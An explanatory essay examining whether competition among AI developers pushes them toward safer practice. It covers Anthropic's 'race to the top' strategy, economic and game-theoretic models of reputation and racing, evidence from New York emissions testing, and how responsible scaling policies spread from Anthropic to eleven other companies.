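# Does Competition Among AI Developers Improve Safety? The Race-to-the-Top Argument

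## What the race-to-the-top argument claims

Proponents of the race-to-the-top argument expect competition among artificial intelligence (AI) companies to push them towards safer practice. In their view, customers, job candidates and the public reward a careful company, and its competitors then copy whatever earned the reward. The opposite is a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety because caution is expensive, slows them down or loses them customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has done the most to promote the race-to-the-top argument. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's seven values.

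### The developers and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (which released ChatGPT in November 2022), Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Anthropic (which makes Claude). In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that "three, four, maybe five" companies, all American, had been able to build frontier models until the Chinese company DeepSeek joined them. Chinese developers have stayed close behind. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in October 2026 that China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched its own Mythos model at exploiting software flaws.

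Seven people left OpenAI together at the start of 2021 to found Anthropic, among them Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, now the company's president. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the two described their plan to train large models and do safety research on them as a "focused research bet." Dario Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the founders doubted whether OpenAI's leaders took the dangers seriously enough.

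The bet has become very expensive. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021, and $3.5 billion in a single round in early 2025. By October 2026, critics of the company were citing deals for $500 billion of computing. Investors provide sums like these only to companies they expect to stay near the front, so a developer that falls behind risks losing the funding it needs to catch up. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the two companies hurrying to go public, because the first to do so would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent.

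Many people understandably expected a race to the bottom. Testing a model takes time, and an AI company's lead over its competitors is mostly a lead in time. Much of the possible damage would also fall on people other than the company and its customers, so the market does not make the company pay for it. There was also very little law governing AI. Daniela Amodei had worked at the payments company Stripe, where financial regulation constrained even a small start-up, and in the 2022 interview she found it odd that AI had nothing comparable. She said that laboratories that wanted to do the right thing had no clear guidelines and that each was working them out alone.

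Anthropic's first product is a fair example of the problem. The company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release by roughly six months, partly because it did not want to set off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and the race started anyway. Amodei thinks the delay had "real commercial consequences". Apart from any effect on Anthropic's culture, the delay seems mainly to have determined which company released first. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, called the race a "very risky gamble" two years into it.

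### Where the phrase comes from

The idea predates the name. In the 2022 interview, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should stay reasonably close to the state of the art, set a good example and encourage others to follow it, without racing ahead or building far bigger models than its rivals. A year later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that rapid progress might trigger competitive races and lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It only hints at the opposite effect, remarking that other developers have more reason to invest in safety research if it also makes models more valuable to people.

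Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" in September 2023 when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A scaling policy is a company's published rules on which safeguards it needs as its models grow more capable. The RSP sorted models into levels, based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. Anthropic would have to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It hoped that if other frontier companies adopted the same standard, the result would be a race to the top in which "competitive incentives are directly channeled into solving safety problems".

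The reasoning in that sentence is quite specific, and later versions of the argument mostly omit it. Every developer wants to train the next, larger model. If a developer must meet a safety requirement first, the ambition that would otherwise tempt it to skip safety work gives it a reason to finish that work. But the requirement has to bind every developer, because one that waits until it meets the requirement loses ground to rivals that ignore it.

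In Amodei's later accounts, the race to the top works through example and imitation. In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he called it Anthropic's "theory of change", meaning how the company expects its actions to change the world. He said "It's not about being the good guy" but about setting things up so that every company could be one. His example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic funded it for three or four years with no commercial use in sight and published the results, and other companies then set up their own teams. Each time this happened, Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find something new to lead on, which Amodei counted as success. He also told the Council on Foreign Relations that other companies sometimes "do something great and we follow them".

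The fullest version of the argument is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). Amodei writes that a careful developer can lower the risk from other developers' models as well as its own, by showing that responsible practices are possible and by "using market-like forces" to induce others to adopt them. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says it is underestimated because it is decentralised and often implicit.

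Amodei also distinguishes the race to the top from "rushing to build safe AI" before other developers can build the unsafe kind. People often confuse the two because both call for a careful company at the front. In the strategy he rejects, that company makes the world safer by winning, almost regardless of what its rivals do. The race to the top is meant to change how rivals behave, and if they do not change, it has failed however good Anthropic's own models are. Some critics doubt that Anthropic is following this strategy. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) infers from the company's behaviour that it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research.

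Accounts differ on how far ahead the careful company needs to be. According to Constantin's report, Amodei said that the strategy only works at the frontier. Amodei's own words, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are milder: the forces are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". In the November essay, Amodei adds that they still work to some extent for a company that is not leading, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Under the milder wording, a developer could give up part of its lead for safety without losing all of its influence.

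### How one company's caution is supposed to reach another

Amodei gives the most weight to recruiting. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and many of them care about safety. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is plausible, since a company that loses several good researchers for the same stated reason has an incentive to respond. But the evidence is one chief executive's recollection, and he gives no count of the candidates or of the practices that spread.

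Most popular versions of the argument start with customers. Anthropic's statement of values says of reliable and secure systems that "the market agrees". In the November essay, Amodei more cautiously says a similar dynamic "sometimes" occurs with customers. His caution is probably justified. A business that buys an unreliable model suffers from it and complains, so the developer has good reason to fix the fault before a rival does. But the business gains nothing when the developer makes a model harder to misuse for building a biological weapon, and may well find the safeguard a nuisance. Amodei says competitors sometimes cite such safeguards as a reason to choose their models over Anthropic's.

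Public reputation is another source of pressure. "No one wants to look like the irresponsible actor," Amodei told Fridman, and he acknowledged that some companies took up interpretability for that reason. An advantage of this pressure is that it works even on executives who think the danger is exaggerated. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see, so a company can publish an impressive policy document with little effort and get much of the credit that a rival earned by delaying a product.

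Copying published work involves hardly any rivalry. Anthropic has released its interpretability research, and its *Red teaming and model evaluations* recounts that the company also gave away costly data from red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its faults). Others downloaded one of these datasets hundreds of thousands of times. A rival can adopt a free technique without market pressure if the technique is cheap enough to use. A university or charity could provide the same benefit, so this kind of copying supports the case for a commercial safety company only where the research requires a frontier model. Anthropic argued in 2023 that much of it does. Companies can also copy each other's policies, though following a policy takes more than adopting its text.

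Legislation is the slowest way to spread a safety practice, but the only one that reaches companies that do not care about safety. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its scaling policy, it wrote that it had hoped such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. It pointed to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which call for frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A voluntary practice helps by showing that a requirement is feasible, which makes it harder for companies to tell a legislature that it would ruin them. Once the law is in force, competitors must follow the practice too, so the careful company no longer bears the burden alone and companies stop competing on that point.

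People who favour competition often make a second argument: many developers bring different methods and can find one another's mistakes. Dario Amodei gave the arithmetic in the 2022 interview, applying it to research methods within one company. Suppose a safety method catches 90% of a model's bad behaviour. A second method that catches the same 90% still lets 10% through. If the second method's failures are unrelated to the first's, it misses only 10% of the remainder, so 1% gets through. The same reasoning supports having many companies, provided that they really do fail in different ways. This argument conflicts somewhat with the one based on imitation, since a successful race to the top leaves every company doing the same thing. Others care more about power than about error. The programmer Jeremy Howard, in a passage posted by Willison (2026), proposed that the company with the top-ranked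 model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else gets access, partly to avoid "a dangerous power imbalance".

### Three strengths of the claim

Much of the disagreement about the race to the top comes from people defending or attacking claims of different strength.

The weak claim is that rivalry produces some safety gains. A single well-documented case is enough to establish this, and hardly anyone denies it. Even CA23, who calls Anthropic's strategy "deeply flawed", grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

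The middle claim is that the gains outweigh the losses. Amodei holds a version of it. He writes that by operating as it planned to, Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist, and that its record "validates the overall strategy". He claims only that a race was coming anyway and that adding a careful company improved it. He does not say that competition as a whole does more good than harm, and he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Testing his claim requires weighing the practices that spread against whatever Anthropic did to speed up the race, and nobody can observe the world without Anthropic. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, credits the company with real sacrifices but thinks that even the best available developer can fall short of what the situation needs. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*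 (2026), he complains that Amodei asserts his optimism about the outcome more than he argues for it.

The strong claim is that rivalry is sufficient and law is unnecessary. The most useful discussion is "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'", which the former OpenAI researcher Adler published in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, in April 2025. Adler accepts the weak claim, agreeing that customers punish untrustworthy models and that once one company finds a fix, its rivals have to hurry. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. He calls this the "adoption problem", because every relevant developer has to adopt safe enough practices, including those that feel no pressure. One reckless company with a dangerous enough model could undo the good behaviour of the rest. Adler therefore wants to combine the race to the top with regulation, which he calls "lifting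 up the floor".

Adler also notes that Anthropic, to his knowledge, has never made the strong claim, though media coverage sometimes suggests that it has. The record supports this. Daniela Amodei was asking for outside standards in 2022. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei championed regulation alongside the race to the top, and his November 2026 essay is mostly an outline for legislation. In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic went further, admitting that the safeguards for more capable models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". As one example, it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable state attackers, and that doing so will probably require help from governments. The strong claim is still worth testing because, where no law applies, only competition is left to push developers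 towards safety.

### Five questions for any case

Companies that adopt similar practices at about the same time may be copying one another or responding to the same events. Five questions help to distinguish a race to the top from a coincidence.

1. Who moved first? The answer is not always a company. Anthropic credited the nonprofit ARC Evals with originating the approach behind its scaling policy.

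2. Who followed, and when? Amodei said in March 2025 that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months of that policy. Meta, by Adler's count, took 17 months. In a field where a model can be out of date within the year, a practice that arrives so late may have missed the models it was meant for.

3. What did it cost? Rivalry is on trial only when caution is expensive, since a company might adopt a free practice for any reason or none. In October 2026 Amodei published nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially, among them the delayed general release of Mythos, which he thinks "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but suspects that in several of the nine cases other considerations had forced the company's hand.

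4. What else could explain it? Governments press on all the leading developers at once. Several of them had made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic announced its policy, and any of them could see that legislation might follow. A rival's example counts for something only if the follower would have acted later, or less fully, without it.

5. Did it last? A company can adopt a safeguard while it is cheap and drop it once it begins to bind. The promise to pause training was the part of the 2023 policy meant to turn ambition into safety work, and Anthropic gave up its unilateral version in February 2026.

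## When competition rewards safety and when it punishes it

Economists have long studied when a company will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. Roughly, it will do so when the future business it would lose by breaking the promise is worth more than what it would save now. Applied to promises about AI safety, this reasoning predicts a race to the top under some conditions and a race to the bottom under others.

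### What a reputation must be worth

Suppose that a developer saves an amount c in each period by skimping on safety, perhaps by testing a new model for two weeks instead of eight. Outsiders find out with probability q. If they do, the developer loses a reputation worth V, which is the future profit it earns because people trust it. The expected loss is q times V, so skimping pays when

c > qV

If c is $5 million and V is $100 million, the chance of discovery must be at least 5% to deter the developer, and at least 25% if V is only $20 million. Late arrivals usually have a smaller V, so reputation restrains them less.

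Not every market gives a company a V worth protecting. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers is enough to keep a seller honest. They found that companies in a perfectly competitive market always cheat, even if every customer hears at once about any cheating and stops buying. Competition there pushes the price down to the cost of production, so a company gives up no profit by losing future sales. A company stays honest only if customers pay it enough above cost to make their future business worth keeping, an extra payment that Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money".

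This is a problem for the race-to-the-top argument because rivalry can reduce the profits that make a reputation valuable. A price war could give each AI developer less reason to protect its reputation. Klein and Leffler do describe how reputation can still discipline companies after new competitors enter. Companies can spend the extra profit on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as advertising, and this spending works as collateral. By that logic, a developer's brand is much better collateral than its chips, which it could sell.

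Reputation also fails if everyone knows when the business will end. In the final period a company has no future sales to lose, so it cheats. Customers expect this and refuse to pay extra, which makes the period before it the last one that matters. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Klein and Leffler noted that an uncertain end date can prevent this. But a developer that expects one model to decide the race may treat that model as its final period and worry little about what customers will think afterwards.

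Competition also rewards safety less when customers can't tell which company caused a fault, because they then trust the whole industry less and the company responsible bears only part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, suggests that insurers could help with this problem and could also help companies prove to buyers that their products are safe. Car insurers have done something similar by jointly funding a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

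*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), a working paper that preceded Shapiro's 1983 article in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, gave a formula for how much extra customers must pay for quality. In the simplest case, the premium is the interest rate for one period multiplied by the difference in cost between the promised quality and the lowest quality allowed. If the interest rate is 5%, and the good version costs 10 to make and the minimum version 6, the premium is 0.2. It rises to about 2.5 if buyers need ten periods to discover a fault, or to 2 if they face no such delay but have a one-in-ten chance of noticing a fault in each period. Shapiro gave safety features as an example of something buyers find hard to judge even after purchase.

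The formula also shows how regulation can help a market work. If the law raises the minimum standard so that the worst permitted version costs 8 instead of 6, a company saves less by cheating and the premium halves to 0.1. This is one reason to favour Adler's proposal to combine the race to the top with a legal floor.

### Harm to people who are not customers

The inequality omits any damage that skimping does to outsiders. Whether a missing safeguard does 1,000 or a million units of damage to strangers, in the same units as before, the developer still compares 5 with qV, because V is the business the developer could lose and strangers have no business to take away. Economists call this damage a negative externality, and a plainer name is spillover harm. It affects the developer's decision only through somebody the developer depends on or answers to, such as a customer, an employee or a court.

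In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, wrote that companies in most industries make reasonably safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators set rules. They thought all these pressures were weaker for AI.

Customers can't inspect a complex AI system any more than passengers can inspect an aircraft's software, and waiting to see which systems fail is a bad plan if the first serious failure might be catastrophic. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, so it could underinvest in safety without meaning to cheat anyone. The buyer is also often not the person an unsafe system harms. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver as well as pedestrians, so the driver has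 a strong reason to complain. By contrast, when a court system buys software to assess the risk posed by people awaiting trial, any bias in it mostly harms the accused.

Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they do to strangers, but not all of it. If many AI systems together reduce people's trust in what they read online, it is hard to hold any one developer responsible. If a single system causes a disaster, the damage may exceed what the developer and its insurer can pay. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no added reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

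Regulators can act before the harm occurs, but they need to understand the technology, they may be slow, and a company may be able to move abroad. In 2019 hardly any regulation targeted AI. The newer disclosure rules in California, New York and the European Union should at least raise q.

Askell and colleagues then asked what happens when companies are also racing. If the first company to finish gets the largest reward, spending time on safety makes a company more likely to lose it, and one company's shortcut gives the others a reason to take shortcuts too. Drug companies also benefit from speed, but they don't generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have already made established industries bear much more of the cost of their failures.

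The argument depends on a real advantage in going first, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes and use its research, and some studies find that they often do better. If that is true of AI, developers lose less by delaying for testing than they fear. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit. They call this a worst case, since the people who run and staff companies often care about the consequences of their work.

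### When one company's example matters

In a simple example, whether a careful company can influence its rival depends on the size of the reward for caution, P. Two companies each choose between caution and skimping on safety. Skimping earns nothing extra. Caution costs 3 and earns P from customers or recruits who value it. A cautious company loses a further 2 if its rival skimps, because the rival gets to market sooner.

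| Reward for caution (P) | Gain from caution if the rival is cautious | Gain from caution if the rival skimps | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | Both are cautious |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | Both are cautious, or both skimp |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | Both skimp |

When P is 6, each company does better by being cautious whatever its rival does, and when P is 2, each does better by skimping. In both cases, one company's example doesn't change the other's best choice. Each company wants to match its rival only when P is between 3 and 5. In that range, a company that commits itself to caution can lead its rival to be cautious too, and a company that lapses can lead its rival to skimp.

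Even in this middle case, the first company to become cautious is worse off until its rival follows. At P = 4, it loses 1 in every period before then. The rival will follow only if it notices the change and believes it will last. If the rival thinks the first company is less than 50% likely to remain cautious, it can expect to do better by skimping.

A careful company can also change these numbers by publishing safety techniques. If a technique reduces what a company loses by being cautious from 3 to 1, then at P = 4 caution becomes the better choice whatever anyone else does. This may be the most dependable way for a company to spread a practice, because its rival doesn't have to trust it.

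Askell and colleagues reached similar conclusions from a more general version of the table. They argued that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another to do so and if everyone gains a lot when all are careful. It also helps if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one, and if everyone suffers when all are careless. Repeated dealings also make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate.

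They worried most about a harder problem, in which all the companies would prefer that everyone be cautious, but each still gains by skimping. The example produces this problem if P is 2 and each company's skimping also costs its rival 2, perhaps by damaging trust in the whole industry. Mutual caution then costs each company 1 and mutual skimping costs each 2, but a company still does better by skimping, whatever its rival chooses. Setting a good example achieves nothing here, and the companies need an enforceable agreement.

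Other industries offer some evidence about such agreements. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which nuclear operators inspect one another's plants. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful. One possible reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can impose meaningful penalties.

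### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), is older and much more pessimistic. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

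Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is at least as large as en. With μ and e both at 1, this gives 50% for two teams and 80% for five. The reasoning behind the formula is quite simple. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are. But the cut can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't. So extra rivals leave the temptation as strong as before and weaken the reason to resist it. Reducing enmity helps a lot: if e falls to 0.5, the risk is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

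The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues more. Suppose two teams compete with e at 1 and μ at 4, so that differences in capability matter much more than shortcuts. If neither team knows any capabilities, the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the formulas give a risk of about 8%, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble. If each knows both, they give about 23%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

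Adding teams can sometimes reduce the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% for two teams to 0.5% for five. This happens only when shortcuts on safety gain a team very little and teams can't see one another's progress.

The model excludes a race to the top by assumption. Nobody in it pays more for a safer AI or joins a team because of its safety record, so P is zero. The race also happens only once, and nobody can respond to a rival's good behaviour. The model therefore shows how dangerous rivalry is when nothing rewards safety, which Amodei doesn't dispute. The result about knowledge is a bigger problem for the race-to-the-top argument, because imitation requires companies to publish what they do about safety, and a report on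 an AI's dangerous abilities also reveals to rivals how capable it is.

### What newer models change

In more recent work, companies can watch and respond to each other over time, which largely reverses the conclusion about knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm gets too far ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, constant racing by both firms is not stable, but a more restrained pattern is. A firm that is behind still races to catch up, while the leader may pause until safety research or its rival draws level. Once two level firms reach the limit of what is safe, they advance only as fast as safety research does. At intermediate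 risk, either pattern can be stable. This resembles the two-company table, except that fear of a shared disaster, rather than rewards from customers, gives firms a reason to be careful.

In that model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its newest capabilities for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines two firms that would each stop only if the other did. When news of a rival's decision travels very slowly, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain. Faster news usually helps. But when the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can make matters worse, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

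Caution may be stable only when recklessness is more likely than not to ruin a company. In one simple race game, whose rules appear in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 and an unsafe move by 1.5, but each unsafe move adds to the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) compares a company that always plays safe with one that never does. If constant recklessness carries less than about a 52% chance of ruin, mutual recklessness is the only stable outcome. Between 52% and 92%, mutual caution is also stable, and above 92% mutual caution is the only stable outcome. The exact figures depend on the size of the prize. They reflect only the risk to the reckless company itself, not the danger to everyone else.

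*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports the pessimists on both the number of competitors and the value of one company's example. In its model, three developers race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power each developer may use to make models more capable extends this to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, so the comparisons are more informative than the numbers.

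In Gan's model, requiring every developer to devote 25% of its computing power to safety research, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because developers have as much incentive to race as before. Companies could therefore match each other's safety practices and still go much too fast. Gan's developers don't compete for revenue from customers, so the model can't show whether customers would reward a slower company.

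*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does include customers, and in its model competition improves safety. Businesses such as travel agencies use another company's AI model to run their chatbots. A chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking costs the agency money. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs and takes sales from the others, so each has an extra reason to invest in safety. Together they generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits.

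Tsoy's result is probably the clearest formal support for a race to the top, but it concerns the businesses that use AI models. Frontier developers are in the position of the supplier, which may invest too little because those businesses keep part of the benefit of any improvement. The main version of Tsoy's analysis also has only one supplier. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the result is evidence about bad advice and toxic language more than about biological weapons.

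### When customers want leniency

All of this is theory, but a study of car inspections provides some of the best evidence of what companies do when customers would rather have less safety. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined emissions tests in New York State, which licenses private garages and other businesses to carry them out. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution if a car passes when it shouldn't. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by being lenient and profit later from repairs. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

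The researchers obtained records of 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They counted each facility's competitors within 0.2 miles and adjusted for each car's age, mileage, make, model and neighbourhood. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, that increase is equivalent to roughly one in a hundred of the cars that should have failed.

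Garages in busy areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Some facilities, such as those of the New York City police, tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also had little effect on cars from 2001 onwards, for which stricter rules made a common method of cheating harder. For older cars, the effect was about 0.25 percentage points per competitor, nearly three times the average effect. New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones.

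This cheating was illegal, and the state looked for it. In 2010 it conducted nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But the ban was evidently not enough when customers wanted garages to cheat and punishment was unlikely.

The comparison with AI is closest for safeguards that customers find a nuisance, such as filters that block questions about dangerous biology. It is weaker elsewhere because New York's fixed prices left garages with few other ways to compete, whereas AI developers also compete on price, speed and ability. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) shows in a theoretical model that even markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction. Most executives would recoil from helping someone make a biological weapon, but cutting a week from a testing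 schedule probably feels like an ordinary business decision.

### The conditions for a race to the top

Theory predicts a race to the top when most of the following are true.

- Outsiders can see how safe a company's practices are, preferably before anything goes wrong.
- Buyers suffer when safety fails, so they will pay for it or leave without it.
- Caution costs little money or time, and a company that is cautious alone doesn't fall far behind.
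- The company has a profitable reputation and expects to need it for years.
- Rivals can respond, which means that they notice the practice, can afford to copy it and lose something if they don't.

Strength in one condition can make up for weakness in another. With V at 20 and c at 5, the chance of discovery had to be 25%. If a new technique cuts c to 1, a 5% chance is enough. Lowering the cost helps much less when buyers dislike the safeguard itself, as New York's drivers disliked a strict test. The reward for caution is then negative, and the careful company loses customers even if the safeguard is free. Competition should therefore be fairly good at making AI models reliable for paying customers, but bad at stopping those customers from harming others unless recruits, the public or the law reward developers for it.

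## How scaling policies spread from one company to twelve

Defenders of the race-to-the-top argument cite scaling policies more than any other example. Anthropic published the first on 19 September 2023, and within about eighteen months eleven other companies had them too. California, New York and the European Union have since written the idea into law. It is less clear how much rivalry contributed to the spread, because a research group and several governments were also urging companies to adopt such policies.

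### How a scaling policy works

In a scaling policy, the developer names a dangerous ability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protections if a model has it. The research nonprofit METR, then called ARC Evals, described the idea in general terms in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In METR's view, a good policy specifies which test results would make it unsafe to continue, which protections the developer needs, and how the developer will catch warning signs early. The developer should also be prepared to pause if it can't improve its protections in time, and outsiders should be able to check that it keeps its promises.

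METR used biological weapons as an example. Some biologists had argued that language models could guide an attacker through work that currently takes an expert. A developer whose model could do this would need to stop users from getting that help and stop anyone from stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters), because a thief could get around the restrictions. METR thought that if the developer couldn't control how the model was used, it should not deploy it, even inside the company. If it couldn't prevent theft, it should protect the weights as well as it could and stop developing such models until its security improved.

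Anthropic called the levels in its policy AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In its 2023 announcement, a program that only plays chess was at ASL-1. Claude was at ASL-2, the level for models that might give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but only instructions that were too unreliable to be useful or that a search engine could also provide. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could act autonomously at a low level.

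Anthropic later made the weapons threshold more precise. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company compared what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

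Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also lists controls on who has access and security measures against theft.

The threshold was hard to apply. According to Anthropic, its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. The company applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. This counts in the policy's favour, since Anthropic took on a burden without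 being sure that its own rules required it. But the same uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies to do the same.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a different structure, with each model rated from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if the rating was high or below. The high rating for weapons was very close to Anthropic's threshold, covering a model that would enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a known threat.

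### Who followed, and when

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies as of December 2025. The twelve include companies that are not frontier developers, such as Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses; G42, from the United Arab Emirates; Naver, from South Korea; and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

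An earlier METR edition, from March 2025, already included all twelve companies, so those in the last row of the table had policies by then. Meta's date comes from AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies.

| Company | First policy | Lag after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months |
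| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | 16½ months |
| Cohere | February 2025 | About 17 months |
| xAI | 20 February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17 months, 23 months |
| Amazon, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | By March 2025 | About 18 months at most |

The growth seems to have stopped there. Williams and Freund still counted eleven followers in March 2026. Since then, the only visible changes have been revisions to existing policies. For example, an index kept by METR shows that Anthropic reached version 3.4 of its policy during 2026.

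Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". That description fits OpenAI better than DeepMind, which took eight months. Most of the other companies took considerably longer, and events in the meantime matter a great deal in explaining why the policies spread.

### What else pushed the companies

METR, which Anthropic credited with the idea, had been advising several parties on it and published its own account a week after Anthropic's announcement. It hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. When OpenAI did so in December, it credited other organisations with publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies" and linked those words to METR's page rather than Anthropic's. OpenAI could have got the idea from METR directly, though the link is only weak evidence of this because a company might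 avoid linking to a competitor out of habit.

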